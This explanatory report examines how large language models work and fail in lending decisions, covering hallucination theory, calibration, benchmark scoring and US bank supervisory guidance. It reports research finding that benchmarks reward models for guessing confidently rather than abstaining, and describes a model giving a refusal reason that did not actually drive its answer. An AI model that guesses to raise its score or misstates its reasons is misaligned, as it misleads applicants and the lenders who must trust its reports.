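# Limits of large language models in high-stakes decisions: uncertainty, error, robustness and self-knowledge, with lending as the main case

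## What a next-token model computes and what a lending decision demands

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Its main component is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most current models have billions of them. Developers set the parameters by having the network repeatedly predict the next word in a huge body of writing. ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs that received further training. Banks have begun to try such models on loan files, for example to check an application against the bank's own rules.

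A language model used for lending decisions has to give the right answer, not just a fluent one, and give the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. If the applicant's file doesn't settle the question, someone needs to know that. A refused applicant may also want to know why. We can find out whether a given model meets these requirements in a given task largely by measuring it, but the measurements are hard to interpret without some idea of what the model computes.

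### From prompt to answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each, while words in other languages are split into more tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Numbers can also be split unevenly. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) gives the example of "123" as one token and "124" as two, and attributes weakness in arithmetic to such splits.

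Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If u_i is the score of token i, and τ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ).

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a special token that marks the end. The parameters do not change during this process. Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example, with a toy vocabulary of four words scored 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The differences between the rows below come only from the temperature.

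| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the program ends up picking the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, the same model then gives the same text for the same input, but for most writing that text is dull and repetitive. Sampling at temperature 1 can produce odd sentences, because the many unlikely tokens together have enough probability to turn up fairly often.

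Setting the temperature near zero makes a model's answers steadier but not more reliable, though a lender may be tempted to treat steadiness as reliability. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40. At temperature 0.1, the same scores give "yes" a probability of about 0.98, even though the loan file is no clearer and the network has computed nothing new.

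The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule, which *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) writes as a product of conditional probabilities:

P(t₁, …, t_m) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(t_m | t₁, …, t_{m−1}).

*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, points out that the most probable next token may not begin the most probable sentence. If one opening has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, the product is 0.30, while an opening at 0.4 with a continuation at 0.9 gives 0.36. The product also shrinks with length, so a credit memo of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only about 0.13. That is the probability of the exact wording, not the probability that the memo is correct, and a paraphrase with the same meaning would have a different figure.

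### Pretraining and post-training

A language model learns next-token prediction during pretraining. At each position in the training text, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In the toy example, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. According to Krishnamurthy, the training text contains between 1 and 20 trillion tokens.

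The result is a base model, which can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which researchers asked one of OpenAI's GPT models to translate "The small dog" into French, and it output "The small dog crossed the road."

Post-training covers everything done to the base model after pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and training raises the probability of the chosen one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and is rewarded for correct answers.

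Krishnamurthy shows that most of these methods share one objective. Training looks for the model π that maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R scores a complete answer y to a prompt x, π_ref is the model before this stage, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The second term ties the finished product to the base model.

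The common dismissal that a language model "only predicts the next word" is accurate about how the model produces text but out of date about what training rewards. Current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, still generate one token at a time from a probability distribution, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. But the reward in the last stage of training depends on the finished answer, so the probabilities reflect which lines of working led to correct results as well as what tends to come next in human writing. Such a model may also call a calculator or search a database by generating tokens that other software carries out as commands.

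The gain is limited to answers that a program can check, such as whether 2,850 is less than 3,000. Training on text that no program can mark, such as a paragraph on whether a borrower's management is credible, has to rely on preferences instead.

### Why a likely sentence need not be true

The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts the next token in a text, whether or not the text is true. For well-known facts, such as "The square root of 4 is 2", the likely token is usually also the correct one, because many documents state these facts correctly.

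Sentences such as "the applicant's income meets the requirement" are ordinary in lending, and a language model can produce one for any applicant. Whether the sentence is true depends on one or two numbers in the applicant's file. If the network picks up the wrong number, or the number is missing, softmax still returns probabilities that add up to one and the program still picks a token. The model outputs a statement that the file doesn't settle the question only if training has made such a statement likely.

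Post-training narrows the gap between likely and true answers but doesn't close it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from a preference dataset in which the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the answer marked as better claims that in the US all processed foods in bottles are "smoothies". When the program behind a verifiable reward checks only form, such as a required phrase or a valid data format, a model can also earn full marks for a correctly formatted "yes" that is wrong. Plausible, confidently stated falsehoods are called hallucinations, and there is a body of theory on why they survive training.

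### Where language models enter lending

Most proposed uses of language models in lending stop short of making the credit decision. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes models that extract figures from tax forms, bank statements and pay stubs, note what is missing, and prepare the case for a reviewer. In commercial lending, they can draft the credit memorandum, which sets out the case for or against a loan. In consumer lending, they can guide applicants through the process, explain things in plain language and write messages to existing borrowers. Explaining things in plain language is close to writing the reasons for a refusal.

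Scoring is the more ambitious use. *LendNova* (2026) presents a system that assesses credit risk from the raw text of credit-bureau records. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on language models in credit risk, published from 2020 to 2025. That count indicates how much research exists, but not how many lenders let such models make any decisions.

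*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria. The system used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to turn the bank's corporate lending policy into 36 rules and then check 11 real applications against each rule, 396 checks in total. The applications contained 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about, and the system flagged 11 of them. It also found problems that human reviewers had missed. It raised false alarms too, but nobody counted them all because that would have taken too much expert time. Thirteen known exceptions are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The evidence supports little more than the use Voboril recommends, which is to assist reviewers.

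These uses are high-stakes partly because of the money involved. A wrong approval can end in a loss, and a wrong refusal turns away a good customer. A bad loan eventually shows up in the lender's books, but a wrongly refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender has no record of the mistake.

A refused applicant is badly placed to find an error in how the software read their documents. The refusal letter does not normally show which figure the software took from which payslip, and someone who needs the money soon may apply elsewhere. This is one reason why explanations matter so much in lending. US law requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice, which either gives the specific main reasons or tells them of their right to obtain those reasons. If the stated reason is wrong, the applicant may spend months correcting something that did not cause the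 refusal.

### An invented lender

An example with fixed numbers makes the problem easier to handle. The lender described here is invented, and so are all its figures.

A lender receives 10,000 applications a year and uses a language model to check whether the applicant's verified income in each file meets its minimum. To test the model, staff worked out the right answers for 500 files by hand and compared them with the model's. The model was right on 480, or 96%. Each wrong answer costs the lender $1,000, and having a person check a file costs $25.

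If the model's 96% score held for a full year, it would give 400 wrong answers on 10,000 files, at a cost of $400,000. Having people check every file would cost $250,000, so using the model with no checks would be more expensive, assuming the people make no mistakes. The model can still save money if the lender has some way to tell which files need a person, but the 96% score doesn't help with that.

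### Four limits

Four separate things can go wrong in the lender's income check, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Uncertainty means that the available information does not determine the answer, either because information is missing or because the question is ambiguous. For example, the file may contain two payslips when the lender's rule requires three. Or the file may be complete, but the rule uses the word "income" without specifying whether overtime counts.

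*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction inside the model, using two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one right continuation, so any doubt reflects a lack of knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so even a perfect model would be unsure of the next word. The researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. Where it was confident and the small model was not, they classed the small model's doubt as lack of knowledge. Simple classifiers given only the small model's internal activity predicted these cases well. The models are now old, and the method carries over to lending only in part. A larger model may have more information about lakes, but it has no access to a payslip that nobody sent. For a lender, the practical question is who can resolve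 the doubt. The applicant can supply the payslip, and whoever wrote the policy can say whether overtime counts.

The Erste Bank prototype could return the verdicts "missing information" and "manual review required", and did so in 25 and 2 of the 396 checks, respectively. It still missed a problem in one application, which ended with a list of covenants (conditions that a borrower accepts, such as keeping a financial ratio above some level) from an earlier loan. Voboril reports that the system could not determine whether the covenants applied to the old loan or the new one, so it failed to flag that the new loan had none.

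Error is simpler because the file is complete and the question is clear, but the model's answer is wrong. Suppose the minimum income is $3,000 a month after tax, and the payslip shows $3,600 before tax and $2,850 after. The model uses the pre-tax figure and answers "yes". The lender's test on 500 files counts wrong answers like this one, and error is the only one of the four limits that the test measures directly.

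Robustness means that the answer stays the same when only irrelevant features of the input or the run change. A model lacks robustness if it answers "yes" when the payslips come first in the file and "no" when the bank statements do, or if it gives a different answer for the same file the next morning. Running 500 files once each cannot reveal either problem. Robustness is also independent of error, since a model that always uses the before-tax figure is consistent but wrong whenever the difference matters.

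At Erste Bank, Voboril ran the rule extraction on the policy five times. Of the 37 distinct rules found, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This is encouraging for reading the policy, but Voboril did not repeat the runs for the verdicts on applications, which are the part that affects a borrower. *LendNova* states more generally that prompted language models are often inconsistent in quantitative tasks, though its sources for this claim are from 2021 and 2023.

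Self-knowledge is a model's ability to report correctly what it knows, what it can do and why it answered as it did. Suppose the model answers "no" to a loan application and, when staff ask why, writes that the applicant's job began too recently. Staff change the start date to five years earlier and run the file again. The answer is still "no", so the start date alone did not decide the answer, and a refusal letter that gave it as the reason would mislead the applicant.

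The closest evidence from credit concerns language models that explain another model's scores. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compares two jobs for a language model used alongside a conventional scoring model. In one, it is given a ranking of the factors behind the scores and must report that ranking accurately. In the other, it must work out the ranking itself. The paper concludes that language models are best used to put an auditable ranking into words and should not replace the methods that compute it. The invented lender has no such ranking for its income check. The same model gives the answer and writes the reason, and staff can find out whether that reason led to the answer only by changing the file and running the model again.

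## Why next-token training leaves confident errors

Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text, but correcting that text would not remove the rest. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show why we should expect false sentences even from a model trained only on true ones. They find that pretraining produces the errors, and that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, which gives developers a reason to leave many of the errors in place. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

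### Writing a true sentence and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that looks easier than writing, deciding whether a given sentence is valid, which they call the is-it-valid problem. They prove that if a model's probabilities do not separate valid sentences from errors, the model must also write errors.

Every plausible text on a subject belongs either to the set of valid texts, V, or to the set of errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains only valid texts. In the is-it-valid test, a model must classify texts as valid or as errors. Half of the test texts are valid, in the proportions in which they occur in training, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. It classifies a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of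 possible errors.

Let err be the share of false texts in what the model writes, and err_iiv the share of test texts that it sorts wrongly. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two follows from considering the two ways a text can be misclassified. An error that passes as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it is at least twice as likely in the model's output as in the test. Valid texts that fail have low probabilities under the model, yet they make up some share of the training text. A calibrated model writes low-probability texts about as often as the training text contains them. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this output and the rest is false.

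Suppose the training text doesn't contain a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the model sorts every date as an error. It is wrong about the valid date, which makes up half of the test. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%. If the model has learned the birthday, it sorts every date correctly and the formula gives no minimum above zero.

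The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates, names and amounts. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant meets the minimum income, the term equals one because one answer is right and one is wrong, so the formula gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain. With two choices, the model's error rate is at least the share of test texts that it sorts wrongly at the best threshold.

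The other correction, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that has a probability above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Calibration usually means that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. A small δ is a weaker form of calibration, for a single threshold and for whole texts. Pretraining makes δ small because correcting a mismatch between the two shares lowers the loss. If the model produces high-probability texts too rarely, for example, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above one and rescaling the total to one lowers the loss. The size of δ equals the slope of the loss as that number changes, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss, provided that the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

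A calibrated model is not necessarily accurate, since a model that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. Some evidence suggests that real base models are calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

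A model can state a false answer confidently without assigning it a high probability. In the birthday example, each date has a probability of about 0.3%, but the model still states one as fact because people write about birthdays that way. The training text may also contain admissions of ignorance, but a calibrated base model produces them only as often as the training text does.

### Facts that occur only once

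Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents. They are more likely to get arbitrary facts wrong, such as a stranger's birthday, because no pattern predicts them. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for such facts from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

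The proof holds even if the model remembers everything it has seen only once. It uses an estimator due to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample made up of items that appear once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 birthday statements, 800 about a few dozen celebrities and 200 about people who appear once each. The next statement from the same source then has a roughly 20% chance of being about someone who is not in the sample. A calibrated model writes about such people as often as the source does, and it can only guess their birthdays.

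The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects this to the is-it-valid problem. A birthday missing from the training data has no influence on training, so the proof can treat it as drawn at random after training ends. Any rule for sorting valid answers from invalid ones therefore gets half the test wrong on these questions, on average, and doubling that half gives the full share of unseen facts.

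With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, the full result holds for any training method with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about 0.005. The third term depends heavily on the amount of data. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion, so 20% is a good approximation only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also show that this minimum could not be raised much, because a calibrated method that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the rest has an error rate close to sr.

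The idea goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), first circulated in 2023. The paper's example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but if the same model writes whole sentences of this kind without a source, nearly all of them will be false. The original proof covered text written without a prompt and did not allow for "I don't know". The later work added prompts and the option to answer "I don't know".

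In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They first trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the formula because miscalibration also grew. They then trained four small neural language models on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts occurred only once.

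They also deliberately made models less calibrated. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% in one model, T5-Small, without reducing its accuracy. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chat models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%. The experiments support the link between rare facts and false output more firmly than they support reducing calibration as a remedy. The models are very small by current standards, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

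### A little-known borrower

A lender's customers are mostly people and firms that few documents mention. Suppose a loan officer gives a model no documents and asks it when a family bakery opened. The date may appear in one local newspaper article or nowhere in the training text. Articles about bakeries usually give a year, so a base model gives one too. The same question about a large listed bank would probably get the right answer, because thousands of documents repeat the date. A loan officer who first tried the model on well-known companies would overestimate its accuracy.

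The singleton rate doesn't explain the errors that models make about a document they are given. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must invent facts about a supplied text, since software or a person can check the answer against the source and discard it if it doesn't match. Models still make such errors, including in summaries when told to use only the source.

When the invented lender's model uses income before tax instead of after, the right figure is in the same file. The failure is closer to what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, one that could in principle represent the task but does it badly. Invented references to books and articles are another case. They are among the best-known hallucinations, even though most publications appear in many places and few are therefore singletons. A file with a missing payslip is more like the birthday example, because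 nothing the model has received determines the answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. A guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

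Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini's accuracy is almost five points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini got 43% right and o4-mini 21%. OpenAI's post reports somewhat different figures for the same two models, with the same pattern. Both models are now old, and they differ in more than their tendency to guess. Still, the comparison shows that accuracy can rank two models in the wrong order for anyone who bears the consequences of mistakes.

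The lender could make this error with its own test. Its current model scored 96% on the 500 test files. Suppose a second model passes 30 of those files to a person, gets 465 right and makes 5 mistakes, for a score of 93%. Over 10,000 applications, the current model would make 400 mistakes at $1,000 each, for a total of $400,000, despite its higher score. The second would make 100 such mistakes and pass on 600 files at $25 each, for a total of $115,000.

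Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine give no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (a multiple-choice science test), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). In the tenth, WildBench, other language models grade answers to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might be graded unhelpful and get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

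The survey shows that the incentive to guess existed, but not how much of the hallucination in current models it explains, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Developers can also resist the incentive, which is another reason for caution about how much it explains. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model declined most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate as a result. OpenAI also concedes in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the test question, so that a model can guess or abstain accordingly.

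### Whether errors pile up in long answers

According to an older argument, long answers will almost always contain an error. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. At e = 0.01 and n = 200, that is 13%.

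The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every token as a separate draw with the same risk. Most tokens in a 200-token credit memo are routine wording that could hardly make the memo false. If only five tokens, such as the income figure and the verdict, carry a 1% risk each, the memo is right with probability 0.99^5, or about 95%. The formula also counts a harmless synonym as an error. But dependence between tokens can make things worse. If the memo wrongly uses pre-tax income, every ratio the model computes from it will be wrong too.

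An answer can also still be right after a wrong token. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that software can check the text as it is generated, go back and try another continuation. Reasoning models can correct earlier steps in their working. If every extra token added the same risk, writing out the working would lower accuracy, but it raises accuracy considerably on tasks such as counting letters. Kalai and colleagues report in the preprint that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and found the single D.

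Newer models show the same effect. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, with 3,000 calls in each setting. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning, and no model did worse with reasoning on any item. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a lender can trust an answer.

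### A shortcut learned from correct answers

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the more serious problem arises earlier, during training. A network learns next-token prediction through teacher-forcing, which means it predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, never from its own earlier output. Those correct tokens can reveal so much of the answer that the network never learns to work out the rest.

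They demonstrated this with a route-finding task. Several arms of equal length run outward from a central point. The model receives the central point, the end of one arm and a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring points, and has to write the route from the centre to that end. The route is easy to find backwards from the end, since only one link leads inward from each point. Working forwards, the model finds only the first step hard, because it has to choose the right arm.

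Under teacher-forcing, the network is given the correct second point when it predicts the third, and the correct third when it predicts the fourth, so it only has to look up the next link in the list. It soon learns this lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. After that, it learns nothing more from the later points, and training doesn't solve the first step without them.

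The researchers trained three models, including a version of GPT-2, on 200,000 examples until they made no mistakes on the training data. On new examples of the same shape, the models found the right route about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, or 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it was the right one. Training the models on the route in reverse order greatly improved the results.

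Another remedy was to hide the correct earlier tokens during training, which removed the shortcut. It worked on some of the easier graphs. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* treats this success as evidence that teacher-forcing causes the failure, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method did not work consistently.

Unlike the errors about birthdays, this failure does not come from missing facts, and more examples of the same kind would not fix it. But the models were small and had to give the route without writing out any steps. A current reasoning model can first write the route backwards, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model has produced itself. The experiment still suggests that a lender should ask for the analysis in a credit memo before the verdict. If the memo must open with "approve" or "refuse",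 that word depends on an analysis the model has not yet written.

### Likely answers come out right more often

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the next-token training task to predict where language models would do well or badly. They expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and somewhat better on likely inputs than on unlikely ones. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The figures below are for GPT-4.

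| Task | What varied | Accuracy, likely case | Accuracy, unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode text in a cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |

In one trial, the coded sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The output is fluent English, and nothing in it signals an error. In another trial, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6 rather than 490.2.

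Lending policies contain many uncommon variants of common rules. Suppose a lender counts 70% of overtime pay as income, while most policies in the training text count all of it or none. If the pattern carries over to lending, the model will be less reliable on this lender's rule than on the usual ones, and its mistakes will look like ordinary policy. McCoy and colleagues did not test lending, so a lender would need to check this on its own files, deliberately including a share of unusual cases.

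*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), by the same researchers, repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its results still varied with probability in the same way. That model is now two years old. The letter-counting results from 2026 suggest that models now find simple tasks of this kind much easier, though that test did not compare likely answers with unlikely ones. As accuracy approaches 100%, there is less room for a difference between them to appear. *Embers of Autoregression* left post-training out of its analysis because pretraining was much longer and probably shaped the models more. Current models undergo enough reinforcement learning that this assumption needs new evidence.

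### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala wrote in the original paper that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, and the 2025 preprint restricts inevitability to base models. Its counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The program never hallucinates, but by the first theorem it cannot be calibrated in the sense of δ, because it abstains far more often than human writers do. Post-training can move a language model toward this behavior.

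According to the preprint, the theorem also holds for any other method that fits a probability distribution to a body of text, whether it produces the text word by word or all at once. Next-token training leads to these errors because it fits such a distribution, so replacing it with another way of fitting the same distribution would not remove them.

The preprint discusses several fundamental limits claimed by other researchers. Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that hallucination is inevitable and show that AI systems err on computationally hard problems. Kalai and colleagues accept that no program can solve every such problem, but they count "I don't know" as a valid response, for example to a request to break a strong code. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) prove that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must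 either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model that abstains gives up some of its range, as the trade-off requires. That loss may be large for a general chatbot, but a lender that wants one income check done properly loses little if the model can't write about anything else, although it pays $25 for each file sent to a person.

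The stronger objection to the preprint's optimism is practical. Someone has listed the questions the database program can answer, but a language model reading a loan file has no such list. It has to abstain on the files it would get wrong and still answer most of the others. The theorems show that this is possible in principle, but not how well any existing model does it. Search doesn't remove the problem either because, as the preprint notes, a model scored on accuracy still gains from guessing whenever its search finds nothing useful.

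Some mistakes also fall outside the theory. In the preprint's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. A lending rule that doesn't specify whether overtime counts can lead to the same kind of mistake.

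## Deciding what the model may do in a lending process

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the lender uses it. Suppose the invented lender's model confuses income before tax with income after tax. If the answer is in a draft that a loan officer rewrites anyway, fixing the mistake takes a few minutes. If the answer goes straight into a credit decision, the lender may lend to someone who doesn't meet its rule. The lender therefore needs to decide what the model may do before testing it, and can use that decision to judge how much testing is worth paying for.

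### A short record for each use

The lender can write a record of about a page for each use of the model, with five entries.

The record begins with the task, described in words that staff can test. "Helps with income verification" is too vague, but staff can recognize a wrong output if the task is "Reads the payslips and states whether monthly income after tax is at least $3,000." The entry should also set limits. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent US guidance, lists what a bank may write down before it starts using a system, including what the system is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it may reach and when a person must step in.

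The next step is to identify who is harmed by a wrong "yes" and who is harmed by a wrong "no". A wrong "yes", for example, can also leave a borrower with a loan they can't afford. The $1,000 that the invented lender assigns to each wrong answer covers only the lender's own cost, so the calculation omits the applicant's loss unless staff record it separately.

The third entry is whether the lender can reverse the mistake. In principle it can withdraw a refusal at any time, but only if someone notices that it was wrong. Staff should record who would notice, how they would find out, and what they could still do by then.

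The fourth entry is how much the model does alone. To fill it in, staff can ask what would happen if the model's output changed from "yes" to "no" and nobody intervened. If a refusal letter would go out, the model is making the decision, even if an employee is nominally in charge. The last entry is what the lender must be able to explain, and to whom.

The record looks quite different for four common uses.

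| Use | Who a wrong output harms | Can the lender reverse it? | What the model does alone | What the lender must explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drafting | Mainly staff who rely on the draft | Yes, until someone acts on the draft | Writes text for staff | Little, if staff check the facts |
| Document reading | Lender or applicant, through a wrong figure | Yes, if someone compares the figure with the document | Supplies facts for a decision | Which document each figure came from |
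| Assisted underwriting | Lender or applicant | Usually before the decision goes out, rarely afterwards | Recommends a decision | The reasons the underwriter acted on |
| Automatic credit decision | Lender or applicant | Seldom | Decides | The specific main reasons for each refusal |

The income check could belong in any of the last three rows. It is document reading if an officer receives the pay figure and applies the rule, and an automatic decision if a "no" triggers the refusal letter, even though the model is the same in both cases. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), another law firm's analysis, likewise says that giving more authority or access to software that acts on a bank's behalf can change the risk even if the underlying model stays the same. Having people check every file is expensive, so the invented lender will have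 a continuing reason to drop the human checks. If it does, it should fill in the record again.

### What US guidance covers

From April 2011, US banks managed the risk of faulty models under guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. These two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A conventional credit score fits that definition.

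The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content and includes LLMs, and agentic AI, which carries out actions. The agencies say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

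The April guidance can apply to only part of a loan decision. If a language model reads the payslips and a conventional scoring model then estimates the risk of default, the guidance covers only the scoring model. Suppose the language model reports an income of $3,600 a month instead of $2,850. The scoring model then calculates correctly from the wrong income, and a bank that tests the scoring model only on clean historical data will not see the error.

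On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a second document that does cover generative and agentic AI. It is meant to support bank examiners, according to the accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" in this framework for everything the government previously called artificial intelligence. The term does not mean that a system surpasses human ability.

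The framework's main principle is that controls may need to be stronger where a failure would have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The OCC does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate risk category, so a wrong income figure is still a credit risk and a misleading letter is still a compliance risk.

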